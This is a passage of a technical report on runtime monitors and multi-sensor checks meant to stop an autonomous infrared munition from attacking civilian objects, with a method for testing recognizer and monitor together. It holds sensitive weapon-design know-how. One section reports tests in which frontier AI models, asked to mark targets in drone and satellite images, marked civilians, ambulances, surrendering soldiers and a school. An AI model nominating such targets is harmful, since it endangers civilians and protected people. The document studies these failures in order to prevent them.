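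An autoencoder should reconstruct images unlike its training set less accurately, so those images should score higher. This monitor still shares the recognizer's camera and training images, and it misses new objects made of familiar parts. If it has learned to reconstruct hot blocks on dark ground, it will reconstruct the tractor quite well.

Failures on small targets are also hard to detect from the sum. If the tractor covers 40 pixels of a 640 by 512 image, it makes up about 0.01% of the pixels in the sum, so the autoencoder could fail to draw it at all and ordinary errors in the background would hide the failure. The designer can run the autoencoder only inside the recognizer's bounding box, but then the monitor depends on the recognizer to put the box in the right place.

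*Ensemble disagreement* uses several networks trained for the same task, usually from different starting weights. The monitor inhibits when their scores vary too much. It works best where the training images don't settle the answer, because the networks then tend to give different ones. It misses errors that all the networks make. If five networks gave the tractor scores of 0.93, 0.91, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.94, the standard deviation would be under 0.02, and the monitor would register strong agreement that the tractor was an armoured vehicle.

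The proof about shared features does not cover an ensemble, since each network calculates its own features. But networks trained on the same images can all lose the same distinction. Gottschalk and colleagues' image classifiers almost always failed together when they were most confident. Monte Carlo dropout, a variant that takes less computation, runs one network several times with random parts switched off. Every run uses that network's weights, so there is even less reason to expect this method to reveal what the network never learned.

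A *separate error predictor* learns from the recognizer's mistakes. A good recognizer makes few mistakes on its own training images, so the designer deliberately creates more:

1. Blur the images, add noise or cover parts of them.
2. Run the recognizer on the results and mark each answer right or wrong.
3. Train a second network to predict, from the image alone, the probability that the recognizer is wrong.

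Unlike a novelty monitor, this one can learn that the recognizer works well in darkness but badly with motion blur, and inhibit accordingly. However, it can only learn about errors that the degradation produces, so it cannot learn about the recognizer's errors on tractors from blurred pictures of armoured vehicles.

The degraded images may even teach the monitor to predict the wrong kind of error. If most of the originals show armoured vehicles, most of the recognizer's mistakes will be missed vehicles. The user loses an opportunity, but no civilian is put in danger. A weapon's monitor has to predict wrong nominations, so its designer needs pictures of things that are not targets, such as tractors, generators and burnt-out cars. The designer should also withhold some of these pictures from the recognizer's developers. If both networks train on all of them, the recognizer will stop making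 those mistakes, which is good, but the monitor will have few examples left to learn from.

### Familiar errors and unfamiliar successes

Novelty monitors rest on the assumption that a network does worse on images unlike its training data. This is often true on average, but a network may handle an unfamiliar image correctly because the features that matter are intact, or fail on a familiar one for no reason anyone can find. Dario and colleagues call a failure on a familiar image an in-distribution error. They cite Guérin and colleagues, who conclude that novelty is at best a rough proxy for error.

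Both cases appear in the runway experiment. With the weakest random noise, the detector was still right on 68% of images, but the novelty monitor rejected almost all of them. On uncorrupted images, the detector errors that the monitor missed were on images it classified as familiar.

A designer may still want the monitor to inhibit the weapon when an image is unfamiliar, to keep the weapon within its validated conditions. This will cause many false inhibitions, and the designer will still need another way to catch errors on familiar images.

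### Three monitors on 79 datasets

*Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021) was an early comparison of three monitors on a small image classifier. The first tried to reconstruct the input image, much as an autoencoder does. The second drew boxes around the classifier's internal values. The third, ODIN, used adjusted confidence scores. Each had beaten its competitors in the paper that introduced it.

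The researchers built 79 test datasets from German traffic signs, Belgian traffic signs and the CIFAR10 photographs. Some included classes the classifier had never learned. Others included images with snow, fog, rotation, sensor faults or adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to fool a network. The researchers scored each monitor on how well it told familiar from unfamiliar images, with 1 for perfect, 0 for no better than guessing and −1 for always wrong.

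The three monitors scored 0.01, 0.23 and 0.03 when Belgian signs appeared among the German ones. Ferreira and colleagues concluded that the monitors were no more accurate than a random one, and found no statistically significant difference between them. Individual results varied widely, with the reconstruction monitor scoring 0.81 on German signs in heavy snow and −0.28 on the same signs in heavy fog.

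On familiar images, the monitors did more harm than good. On the same scale, the classifier alone scored 0.96 on German signs. When a monitor could cancel its answers, the score fell to between 0.50 and 0.64 because the monitors cancelled so many correct answers.

Badly placed limits may explain part of this. ODIN divided the logits by 1,000 before applying softmax, which made the scores of all 43 German sign classes almost equal, at about 1/43, or 0.0233. Ferreira and colleagues had to choose a limit themselves and set it at 0.0237, so the decision depended on the fourth decimal place. In the test with Belgian signs, ODIN flagged 99% of the familiar German signs as unfamiliar. For the reconstruction monitor, they set the limit at the average error on the training images, which is low enough that it is likely to flag many ordinary images. In the tests with new classes, this monitor flagged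 50% to 63% of the images from familiar classes.

The classifier was also a LeNet, a very simple network with about 100,000 parameters. The results are therefore a poor guide to what a designer can achieve now, and software collections such as OpenOOD make it easy to try newer methods. The results are still a good reason not to choose a monitor by its published performance, since all three did well in their original tests.

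### The runway monitors compared with chance

Dario and colleagues ran their 2026 experiment on a small version of YOLOv5, a fast object detector. They split the images by runway because pictures of the same runway are so alike that a random split would have put very similar images in both the training and test sets. The training set had 6,410 images of 22 runways, the validation set had 1,458 images of five, and the test set showed 79 others. They counted a detection as correct only if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes was at least 70% of the total area the two boxes covered.

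They report each result as a share of all images. Dividing by the number of errors gives coverage, and dividing by the number of correct images gives the share of correct images that a monitor blocked. Comparing the two is useful because a monitor that rejected images at random would stop errors and block correct images at the same rate. The figures for the test images without added corruption are as follows.

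| Monitor | Errors stopped | Correct images blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Condition monitor | 23% | 20% |
| Novelty monitor | 20% | 19% |
| Error predictor | 20% | 8% |
| All three together | 48% | 39% |

Only the error predictor did clearly better than chance. The detector was wrong on 21% of the images that the novelty monitor rejected and on 20% of those it accepted, so the monitor's decision carried almost no information about whether the detector was right.

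The novelty monitor also rejected more images than its settings would explain. It checked four image properties, and Dario and colleagues give 1% as an example of how much of each distribution they cut off. Even cutting 1% from both ends of all four would reject at most about 8% of images like those it learned from. The monitor rejected 19% of the test images, presumably because the 22 runways it learned from do not represent the scenery around the 79 in the test set.

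The three monitors' gains nearly add up when they work together, but this would also happen if they rejected images independently of one another. Three independent monitors with the same individual rates would together stop 51% of errors and block 40% of correct images, which is very close to the actual result. Dario and colleagues take the nearly additive gains as evidence that each monitor addresses a different threat, but the result doesn't require that explanation. The combination does stop more errors, but much of the gain comes from rejecting more images.

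Corrupted images changed the picture for both learned monitors.

| Test images | Detector wrong | Novelty monitor: errors stopped | Novelty monitor: correct blocked | Error predictor: errors stopped | Error predictor: correct blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium fog | 26% | 76% | 79% | 22% | 12% |
| Medium frosted-glass blur | 39% | 16% | 22% | 16% | 18% |
| Strong noise | 82% | 100% | 100% | 6% | 46% |

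In medium fog, the novelty monitor's coverage was 76%, but it blocked an even larger share of the images the detector got right. It detected the fog but could not identify which foggy images the detector would get wrong.

In strong noise, the error predictor did much worse than chance. A likely reason is that it only checks the internal values behind objects the detector finds. If noise hides the runway completely, the detector finds nothing, so the predictor has nothing to check and the error goes undetected. Dario and colleagues don't separate missed runways from false detections in these tests, so this explanation is a guess. If it is right, the result matters less for a weapon, because an object the recognizer misses is never nominated as a target.

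They chose simple monitors to illustrate the three types, and better ones may exist. They judge that monitors like these still reject too many good images for safety-critical use. For the infrared munition, a monitor of image properties would make a reasonable alarm for a fogged or failing camera, when blocking every attack is acceptable. A designer should not rely on it to catch errors in clear images, such as the one of the tractor.

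### A vision-language model as the monitor

A *vision-language model* learns from a huge general collection of images and text and can answer questions about a picture. It appeals to monitor designers because its training almost certainly included tractors, and because it has its own features and so may still distinguish objects that the recognizer confuses. The monitor could ask the model what the object is, without revealing the recognizer's label, and inhibit unless the answer is an armoured vehicle.

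Training the monitor differently from the recognizer removes one reason for them to fail together. It does not show how many of the recognizer's errors the monitor would catch, and the available evidence is mixed.

One difficulty, which Alblas and colleagues note, is that military images are scarce in these models' training data. CLIP classified only 45% of the vehicles correctly in the third of their Ukrainian videos, which was of poor quality. They then used CLIP to sort the images into groups and used another model, GPT-5 mini, to describe what the images in each group had in common. For the group that came almost entirely from the poor video, the output listed silhouette, colour, angle, background and lighting, but not the poor quality, which the researchers considered obvious.

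The same method had worked much better on photographs of dogs. When the researchers added rain, snow, blur and black bars, the descriptions included noise, blur and partial occlusion. The researchers had asked what the images shared, not whether their quality was good enough, so a more direct question might have done better on the military images too. They were also looking for patterns in errors after the fact, not checking images during a mission. CLIP served both as the classifier and as the tool for examining its errors, so a monitor built the same way would again share features with the recognizer it checks.

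Telling civilian from hostile objects is harder than naming them. In *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (2026), three small models directed a simulated defence against drones and received pictures of civilian drones. Each model confused civilian and hostile drones at least once. Claude Haiku 4.5 classified one white quadcopter as harmless, citing its camera housing. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the same drone as hostile, citing its "clear quadcopter design with propeller guards". Both explanations sound sensible, so a plausible explanation is not evidence that the answer is right.

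Larger models may do better. In *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026), a near-frontier model recognized civilian camera drones and advised against assigning defenders to them, while a low-cost model treated the same drones as threats. These are examples printed in the paper and do not establish an error rate. A munition without a radio link can also run only models that fit on its own computer, so the low-cost model may better represent what it could carry.

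A designer using test results has to check which classes the test distinguished. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) evaluated publicly available models on military imagery, but merged cars, buses, trucks and tanks into one "vehicle" class, so a model could get a perfect score even if it mistook every tractor for a tank.

The most widely reported tests used the models as recognizers. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) asked frontier models to mark targets in drone and satellite images. Most of the drone images were artificial and showed a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine, with soldiers, civilians, journalists and medics. The models often marked civilians, ambulances and soldiers who were surrendering or incapacitated.

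One test used real satellite images of Minab, Iran, where a primary school stands next to a military complex. A US strike on the school in February 2026 killed more than 150 civilians, most of them children. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*, Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school more often than any other model, in 69% of trials when the researchers said the images were real. A trial counted as marking the school if the model's box covered the building or its point fell inside the outline, so a large box around the neighbouring complex might also have counted.

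The 69% is not a conditional miss rate, because Vals AI says it did not specifically evaluate targeting accuracy, and because a request for targets implies that there are some to find, whereas a monitor would check for a reason to hold back. The tests do undermine the hope that a model will keep an ambulance off a list of targets just because it can recognize one. IBTimes UK quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that today's frontier systems are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, even in authorised settings.

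A vision-language model on the infrared munition would receive the same few dozen pixels as the recognizer. If a tractor and an armoured vehicle can produce the same pixels at that distance, the proof about shared features applies to the image itself, and no model of any size can tell the two apart from that image.

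## Choosing different sensors for the monitor

If a tractor and an armoured vehicle produce the same pixels in the infrared camera, the monitor needs information that the image doesn't contain. The munition can fly closer for a more detailed image, or its designer can give the monitor a sensor that measures a different physical property. *On Perception Safety Requirements and Multi Sensor Systems for Automated Driving Systems* (Cassel, Bergenhem and colleagues, 2020) argues that automated cars need redundant sensor hardware to meet their safety requirements for perception, but that it is hard to specify how much. For a monitor, the number of sensors matters less than whether the new one responds differently to the objects that fool the recognizer.

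### What each sensor measures

The table covers six candidate sensors, and its last column is about the farmer's tractor on cold ground before dawn. *Thermal crossover*, a weakness of infrared cameras, happens when an object and its background reach the same temperature, so the object disappears from the image.

| Sensor | What it measures | What defeats it | Would it separate the tractor from an armoured vehicle? |
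|---|---|---|---|
| Visible camera | Light reflected from surfaces | Darkness, glare, fog, smoke, heavy rain, painted or inflatable decoys | No, it is too dark; in daylight, yes, if the image shows wheels and cab |
| Thermal infrared camera | Heat radiation from surfaces | Thermal crossover, thick fog, heavy rain, some smokes, warm clutter, heated decoys | No, the recognizer already confuses them in infrared |
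| Radar | Distance, speed and strength of reflected radio waves | Clutter such as metal fences and sheds, jamming, metal reflectors used as decoys | Doubtful, unless its resolution is fine enough to show shape |
| Lidar | Distance to many points, from the travel time of laser pulses | Fog, smoke, dust, heavy rain, very dark surfaces, full-size replicas | Probably, if enough pulses hit the vehicle |
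| Radio-emission sensor | Transmissions from the object's own radios or radars | Radio silence, crowded airwaves, decoy transmitters | Only if the armoured vehicle is transmitting |
| Cooperative friend identification | A coded reply from friendly equipment | Dead transponder, wrong codes, jamming | No, neither vehicle replies |

A simple radar would add little because both vehicles are large metal objects that return a strong echo. Measuring speed would not help either, since both can move slowly along a track or stand still with the engine running.

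Lidar is the most promising sensor because it measures shape directly and works in the dark. But size alone may not be enough to tell a military vehicle from a civilian one. A farm tractor is often between 4 and 5 metres long. A battle tank's hull is longer, at about 7 metres, but the M113, a widely used armoured personnel carrier, is just under 5. To separate an M113 from a tractor, the monitor would need enough lidar points to show the tractor's big rear wheels and the open space beneath it, because a handful of points would show only an object of about the right size.

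Friend identification cannot protect the farmer, who doesn't carry a military transponder. A radio-emission sensor could, if the monitor allowed attacks only on targets emitting military transmissions, but that rule would also block every attack on an armoured vehicle keeping radio silence.

None of the six measures whether a vehicle's crew has surrendered.

### Conditions that defeat several sensors

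Two sensors can rely on different physics and still have the same weakness. Lidar and visible cameras, for example, both depend on light that fog scatters. The next table lists conditions that can defeat or badly weaken at least two of the six sensors.

| Condition | Sensors affected together | Sensors that usually still work |
|---|---|---|
| Thick fog | Visible, thermal, lidar | Radar |
| Smoke | Visible, lidar, and thermal if the smoke is made to block infrared | Radar |
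| Heavy rain | Visible, thermal, lidar, and partly radar at short wavelengths | Radio-emission sensor |
| Thermal crossover in poor light | Visible, thermal | Radar, lidar |
| Yard crowded with machinery | Thermal, radar, lidar | Visible, in daylight |
| Full-size metal decoy with a heater | Visible, thermal, radar, lidar | Radio-emission sensor, unless the decoy transmits |
| Radio jamming | Radar, radio-emission sensor, friend identification | Visible, thermal, lidar |

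Thermal crossover tends to occur in the morning and evening, as the ground warms or cools, when the light may also be poor. A visible camera added to cover the infrared camera's weakness could therefore fail at the same time as the infrared camera.

If the monitor requires positive confirmation before it permits an attack, fog that blinds its sensor inhibits the attack. The same fog removes the protection if the monitor, like the Patriot's friend identification, permits an attack unless its sensor contradicts the recognizer. When both sensors must confirm the target, a joint failure requires something that looks like a valid target to both.

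In an invented example, an infrared recognizer mistakes 100 objects for targets, of which 60 are tractors, 25 are generators and 15 are wrecked armoured vehicles that are still hot. A lidar monitor that checks for a target's shape lets through 6 of the tractors, 1 generator and 14 wrecks, so its conditional miss rate is 21%. After a battle, the 100 errors might instead be 60 wrecks, 25 generators and 15 tractors. Even with the same miss rate for each kind of object, the monitor would now let through about 59% of the errors, because wrecks have the right shape. A designer therefore has to base the choice of sensor on a list of the recognizer's likely errors, and update the list when the surroundings change.

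### How dependence returns

Different sensors can end up sharing a weakness through the way engineers install them, use them and train the software that interprets them.

Sensors that share a mount and a window are exposed to the same vibration and ice. Two sensors in one nose also have almost the same line of sight, so a hedge that hides a tractor's wheels from the camera hides them from the lidar too. Placing the sensors a few centimetres apart doesn't help when the object is hundreds of metres away. Seeing past the hedge requires a view from another direction, which a single munition can get by flying round the object. Gottschalk and colleagues showed how much a change of view can help, using digits seen from five angles.

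The monitor must also check that both sensors are observing the same object. It uses time stamps and positions to match a lidar shape with the recognizer's box. If a clock or position error shifts one set of data, the monitor may match the box around the tractor with the lidar shape of an armoured vehicle parked 20 metres away. The lidar would then correctly identify an armoured vehicle, but the munition would attack the tractor.

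*Cueing* means using one sensor to point another. A small lidar often needs cueing because it cannot cover a whole landscape in enough detail. The cue should contain only a direction. If it also contains the recognizer's label, such as "armoured vehicle", and the expected size, software may search the lidar points for the subset that best fits that description, and in a cluttered yard it will often find a subset that fits.

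Training can remove all the benefit of a new sensor. Labelling lidar points by hand is tedious, so developers may copy labels from infrared images that someone has already labelled. If those labels wrongly identify 30 tractors as armoured vehicles, the lidar network learns the same mistake, even though its measurements are accurate enough to tell the two kinds of vehicle apart. Developers can avoid this by taking labels from trial records of which vehicle was parked where.

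Joint training is a less obvious way to weaken a monitor. If developers train two networks together for the best combined answer, each network needs to learn only what the other does not. The lidar network may never learn to recognize an armoured vehicle by itself, in which case it cannot check the infrared network. Separate training is safer for a monitor, although the combined answer may be less accurate.

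A design meant to be redundant can still have several of these links. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype monitor for automated driving that compared the objects a camera and a lidar found near a model car. The monitor reported an inconsistency if the objects' classes, sizes or distances differed by more than set limits. But both channels used the same kind of detector, YOLO Nano, which gives no distances. The lidar supplied those, apparently for both lists. If so, comparing the distances could not reveal a lidar error.

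The monitor also treated two empty lists as agreement, so in a car it raises no alarm when both sensors miss a pedestrian. In a weapon, the recognizer nominates no target when its list is empty, but an empty list from the monitor's sensor must never count as permission.

Aslam and colleagues ran three tests with a stationary car, using a wooden dummy and a toy-sized traffic light. The monitor gave the expected answer each time, which confirms that the comparison logic works. But three tests with no shared error are too few to show how often the channels would be wrong together.

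### One fused network or separate channels

In *early fusion*, one network receives the data from both sensors before recognition. For example, developers can add lidar distances to an infrared image as an extra layer. The network can combine evidence that would be too weak in either sensor alone, such as a faint warm patch and a few points in the shape of a turret. With *separate channels*, each sensor has its own network, and software compares the networks' outputs. This loses some of the weak evidence but shows when the outputs disagree.

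A fused network gives one answer, so the monitor has nothing to compare it with. If the network learned to rely on heat and ignore shape, the lidar data in its input gives no protection. An assessor would have to test for this, for instance by pairing the heat image of an armoured vehicle with the lidar points of a tractor.

Early fusion can still be the better use of a sensor if it makes the recognizer accurate enough. The recognizer in the earlier example made 2,090 errors per 100,000 opportunities. If a separate lidar monitor missed 20% of them, 418 would go uncaught. A fused recognizer without a monitor would do better only if it made fewer than 418 errors, so fusion would have to remove more than four-fifths of the original errors.

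A designer who wants both benefits may feed the lidar to the recognizer as well as the monitor. A misleading lidar shape can then cause both the recognizer's error and the monitor's failure to catch it. The same problem arises when software checks the camera's answer against a fused result that already includes the camera's data, because some of the agreement comes from the shared data.

A related approach adds checks to the fusion process without examining how each sensor reached its result. In *A Plausibility-based Fault Detection Method for High-level Fusion Perception Systems*, Geissler, Unnervik and Paulitsch (2020) compared how detected objects behaved with how engineers expected them to behave, using roadside sensors at a German highway and a city intersection. Such checks can reveal an object that jumps sideways or vanishes. They would not have stopped the attack on the tractor, because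 a tractor at the edge of a field behaves as plausibly as an armoured vehicle.

### Turning disagreement into a diagnosis

When two channels disagree, at least one is wrong or the comparison has raised a false alarm, and the disagreement alone doesn't show which. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) presents a method for working this out from several comparisons. Each comparison is a test that passes or fails, and an algorithm searches for the smallest set of faults that could have produced the full set of results, called the *syndrome*.

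Suppose a munition has separate infrared, radar and lidar channels that each classify an object. The infrared channel classifies it as an armoured vehicle, and the other two classify it as a tractor. A single fault in the infrared channel would explain why it fails its comparisons with both radar and lidar. If the infrared channel were correct, radar and lidar would both have to be wrong in the same way, so the algorithm attributes the fault to the infrared channel.

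Now suppose the infrared and radar channels both misidentify the tractor, and only the lidar channel identifies it correctly. A single lidar fault would explain the syndrome, so the algorithm diagnoses the lidar channel as faulty. Choosing the smallest set of faults assumes that shared failures are rare, which is the assumption a monitor's designer most needs to question.

Antonante and colleagues prove how many faults such tests can identify. They call a system *κ-diagnosable* (κ is the Greek letter kappa) if the syndrome always identifies every active fault, provided there are no more than κ of them. If each test compares two outputs, and may pass when both are wrong, one of the conditions is

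κ ≤ (N − 1) / 2

where N is the number of possible faults. With one possible fault in each channel, two channels give a κ of zero, so no fault can be identified with certainty. Three channels that are all compared with each other can identify one fault, and identifying two at once takes at least five channels. Real channels have several possible faults each, which makes the count more complicated.

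They also offer a probabilistic version, because real tests sometimes miss faults or raise false alarms. In the model they favour, each fault has its own chance of making a test fail, and

p(test passes) = product of (1 − d) over the active faults × product of (1 − a) over the inactive ones

Here d is the chance that the test detects a given fault and a is the chance of a false alarm. If d is 0.9 for both channels and there are no false alarms, the test passes 10% of the time when one channel is wrong and 1% of the time when both are. But two channels that both call a tractor an armoured vehicle will pass the comparison every time. The model therefore overstates the test's ability to catch common-mode failures, which is dangerous. The framework allows other models, so a designer could set a separate pass probability for when both channels are wrong, measured on real joint failures.

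They tried the method on Apollo, Baidu's driving software, in a simulator. Eighteen tests compared the outputs of the camera, radar, lidar and fusion software to find missing objects, wrong positions and wrong classes. The probabilistic method correctly judged 93% of the possible faults as present or absent, but most were absent, and it found only about 67% of those that were present. The number of simultaneous faults the system was guaranteed to identify depended heavily on the tests. It was up to five if every test always detected a fault, three if tests could pass when both outputs were wrong, and zero if a test could pass whenever any fault was present.

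Deciding whether anything was wrong was easier than diagnosing the fault. A crude rule that raised an alarm whenever any test failed was right 89% of the time, compared with 77% for the probabilistic method, which sometimes classified a failed test as a false alarm. A weapon's monitor should use the crude rule, because the monitor can inhibit without knowing which channel is at fault. The diagnosis is more useful to engineers afterwards, when they decide which component to repair.

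In one simulated run, a deer crossed the road in front of the car. The camera and lidar channels both missed it, but the radar channel detected it, and the disagreement raised an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision. The car needed about 1.4 seconds to stop. Closer to the car, the deer briefly left the radar's field of view. The camera and lidar channels both still showed a clear road, so the alarm stopped.

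The camera and the lidar work on different physical principles, so their shared miss probably came from training. The camera network learned from a driving dataset whose labels cover vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and signs, and the lidar network may have had a similar gap. The radar channel reported an obstacle without having to recognize it as a deer. A gap in training could also make a lidar network trained only at the winter range miss the difference between a tractor and an armoured vehicle, even though the difference was present in its data. Measuring the object's length and height with conventional software would avoid some of that risk.

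### What field data show about dependent errors

A designer would like to know how often real sensors are wrong together. Berk, Kroll and colleagues, engineers at Audi and the Technical University of Munich, studied this question for automated driving in *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* (2017). They describe physical causes that last a few seconds and can spoil several measurements in a row, such as a gust of rain, a low sun or an object that reflects poorly. They studied the effect on several sensors with a synthetic case in which the system fails when more than half the sensors are wrong. They concluded that road tests could feasibly establish the reliability of such a system if the sensors' errors are only weakly dependent.

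Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2018), in *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen*, put the dependence into a formula. They assume that every sensor has the same error rate, p, and that errors in any two have correlation ρ. The chance that one sensor is wrong when another is wrong is then

p(second wrong given first wrong) = p + ρ(1 − p)

When p is small, this is almost equal to ρ. The approximation fails if the recognizer and its monitor have different error rates, as they usually do.

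Their model is a version of Eckhardt and Lee's in which the difficulty of an opportunity follows a standard curve called the beta distribution. It can show what a third sensor would add. With invented values of 1% for p and 0.2 for ρ, the expected numbers of false confirmations per 100,000 opportunities are as follows.

| Sensors that must all agree | If errors are independent | With ρ at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
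| One | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Two | 10 | 208 |
| Three | 0.1 | 71 |

The third sensor reduces the errors by a factor of about three instead of a hundred. The calculation needs a measured ρ, and the 2018 paper lists the dependence between sensor technologies among unsolved problems.

Later work addressed a related problem, that establishing what was really on the road takes a lot of labelling. *Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities Without Ground Truth* (Kryda, Berk and colleagues, 2021) used real data to estimate each sensor's reliability from the pattern of agreement among five sensors with overlapping views. When checked against high-resolution lidar and human labels, the estimates had the right order of magnitude but did not match exactly.

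Before comparing sensors, software has to decide which detections belong to the same object. *Associating sensor data and reference truth labels* (Kryda, Qiu and colleagues, 2021) tracked objects over time, grouped nearby tracks and converted the groups into yes-or-no records for each sensor. *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth* (Kryda, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) applied a similar approach to the public Waymo driving data. Its estimates were close with some settings, but the results were not robust when the settings changed.

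These studies estimate how reliable each sensor is, not how often two sensors make the same error. Agreement alone doesn't show how often that happens. If two sensors both report an armoured vehicle on 50 occasions, the records are identical whether all 50 reports are right or 10 of the objects were tractors. An analyst has to assume something about how the sensors' errors are related or find out from another source what the objects were.

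Studies of driving in fog, rain and snow usually report average accuracy for each sensor or combination of sensors, which also doesn't show how often different sensors miss the same objects. If a camera misses 30% of objects in fog and a lidar misses 20%, they could both miss anywhere from 0% to 20%. The lidar might catch every object the camera misses, or only a third of them. Researchers could settle the question by publishing the number of objects that both sensors missed, which would take almost no extra work because they already have the labels.

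Even that number would have to be used carefully in a weapon programme. Driving studies concentrate on missed objects because a car must not hit anything, but the monitor's designers need to know how often two sensors misidentify a harmless object in the same way.

### Munitions with two or more sensors

Several existing munitions combine different types of sensors. The German SMArt 155, an artillery shell that releases two target-seeking submunitions, uses infrared sensing and millimetre-wave radar. The Swedish-French BONUS pairs infrared sensors with a laser that measures an object's height profile. StormBreaker, an American glide bomb, carries a millimetre-wave radar, an infrared camera and a sensor that can follow a laser spot.

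These weapons show that several sensors can fit in a small munition, but they are much weaker evidence about how often those sensors fail together. Public accounts mostly list the sensors and sometimes report hits, which measure the performance of the whole weapon. Suppose a trial fires 100 shots at real armoured vehicles and 90 hit. Because the trial includes no harmless objects, it cannot show how often the sensors would all mistake a tractor for a target. No public trial of these munitions appears to report both the errors each sensor made and how many of those errors the sensors shared.

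The sensors may also not be divided into a recognizer and a monitor. If software combines all their data into one decision, there is no separate permission, and a conditional miss rate has no meaning. To rely on experience with such a weapon, a buyer would need the designers to replay trial recordings that include harmless objects through each sensor's channel separately.

### What another sensor costs

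Like any added check, a second sensor blocks some correct attacks. It blocks fewer when both channels fail to confirm the same armoured vehicles, but joint failures increase when both mistake the same harmless objects for targets. A good pair therefore agrees on armoured vehicles without sharing errors on other objects.

Bad weather can lead the monitor to block far more attacks. A monitor that requires a lidar shape will block almost every attack in thick fog. If fog covers the area on a third of mornings, commanders will press for a way to switch the requirement off. The designer should decide how to handle fog before choosing the sensor, perhaps by accepting that the weapon does not attack in fog or by paying for a radar with finer resolution.

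A small munition also has little spare weight, space or electrical power. Aslam and colleagues wanted a high-resolution lidar for their model car but had to use a smaller depth camera because the power supply was too limited. A similar compromise on a munition could leave too few points on a distant vehicle to show its shape. Lidar and radar also emit signals that an enemy may detect, and any extra sensor makes an expendable weapon more expensive.

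Adding a lidar increases the validation work more than it increases the number of parts. The original training set has several thousand infrared images but no lidar data, so the developers have to return to the range and to farms to record with both sensors at once. They need to show where each sensor works and how often the two make the same error. The weapon's validated conditions then shrink to those in which both sensors have been shown to work. If the infrared recognizer is valid at distances up to 2 kilometres and the lidar shows shape only within 500 metres, the pair can be trusted only within 500 metres, and the munition must still be able to turn away at that distance.

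For the infrared munition, a monitor that combines a lidar with its own window, a conventional shape measurement and labels from trial records would be a reasonable first choice. It addresses the known confusion with tractors and works before dawn. It would not stop an attack on a hot wreck, and it would make the munition useless in fog. If wrecks are the more common error where the weapon will operate, the money would be better spent on a sensor or a closer view that can reveal damage.

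## Testing the recognizer and monitor together

The designer of the lidar monitor has good reasons to expect it to catch the recognizer's errors on tractors, but a buyer needs to know how many it catches. Only a test of both components on the same opportunities can measure that.

### Writing the claim

The claim should state a conditional miss rate for a named condition and a confidence level. For the infrared munition, it might read, "Over farmland before dawn, at 200 to 500 metres, with a clear window and no fog, the monitor permits at most 5% of the recognizer's wrong nominations, with 95% confidence." A second claim should limit false inhibitions in the same condition, because a monitor that always inhibits would satisfy the first.

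A single miss rate for all conditions can hide the dangerous ones. Suppose testers record 200 recognizer errors through an iced window and 60 on farm machinery in clear images. The monitor stops all 200 of the iced-window errors and 30 of the farm machinery errors. Its overall conditional miss rate is under 12%, but it misses half of the errors on farm machinery.

Engineers often leave the conditions vague. For *An Investigation of Challenges Encountered When Specifying Training Data and Runtime Monitors* (2023), Heyn, Knauss and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners who develop learned components for critical systems. One, whose team was supposed to collect data under "varying weather conditions", asked what that meant. Another wanted to know how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow. Five of the ten said the safety standards their companies used gave no suitable guidance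 on developing such components.

Testers can avoid some of this by defining each condition with measurable quantities, such as ground temperature and visibility, and a list of object types. They should write the definitions before collecting data. Otherwise, someone could later redefine a condition to exclude the failures.

### Collecting sealed data

Hodge and colleagues describe a development process in which independent testers verify a model before deployment, using data that the developers did not have during training. To test a recognizer and monitor together, the testers have to withhold the data from both development teams, including whoever sets the monitor's limit. The developers hand over fixed versions of both components before anyone opens the data. Each test set can be used only once, because if the developers study the failures and retrain, their next version has in effect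 learned from the test.

Testers should establish each object's true identity with instruments rather than rely on the developers' labels, because wrong labels can hide joint failures. On a range, each vehicle can carry a satellite navigation logger, and software can combine its position with the munition's position and camera direction to identify the vehicle in each image. A thermometer on the engine cover can record how hot the vehicle was. If two vehicles stand 3 metres apart and the loggers are accurate only to 5 metres, the testers also have to survey the parking spots. They also need a camera covering the range to detect objects without loggers, such as a neighbour's tractor.

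The testers choose harmless objects using the dependence analysis and advice from people who know the area. They can include far more tractors, generators and wrecks than a munition would meet in service, because the conditional miss rate counts only the recognizer's errors. This makes errors much easier to collect. But the trial does not measure how often the recognizer errs in service, and the overall miss rate depends on the mix of objects the testers chose, so they should report a separate rate for each kind of object.

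### Scoring the monitor on the recognizer's errors

The scoring then takes five steps:

1. Run the recognizer on every opportunity, with the monitor unable to block it, and log each nomination.
2. Use the instrument records to mark each nomination right or wrong.
3. Run the monitor on the same opportunities and log whether it permits or inhibits.
4. Fill in a two-by-two table for each condition.
5. Calculate the conditional miss rate and its upper confidence limit.

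If the weapon's software skips recognition whenever the monitor inhibits, the errors that the monitor would have stopped never reach the log. Every logged error is then one the monitor missed, so the monitor's coverage appears to be zero.

The testers don't need to see inside either component, which helps when a supplier keeps its model secret, as one practitioner told Heyn and colleagues. But the buyer's contract must give the testers the outputs of both components for every opportunity.

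An invented trial in one condition might produce this table.

| | Monitor permits | Monitor inhibits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nomination is correct | 350 | 30 | 380 |
| Nomination is wrong | 32 | 48 | 80 |

The monitor made the right decision on 398 of the 460 nominations (87%), but it permitted 32 of the 80 wrong ones, a conditional miss rate of 40%. If the 80 errors are independent of one another, the upper 95% limit on that rate is about 50%. The monitor also blocked 8% of the correct nominations.

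### How many errors are enough

The smallest useful test is one in which the monitor stops every error. If its true conditional miss rate is q, the chance that it stops n independent errors in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. To claim a rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence, the testers need n large enough that a monitor with a rate of exactly 5% would pass by luck no more than 5% of the time:

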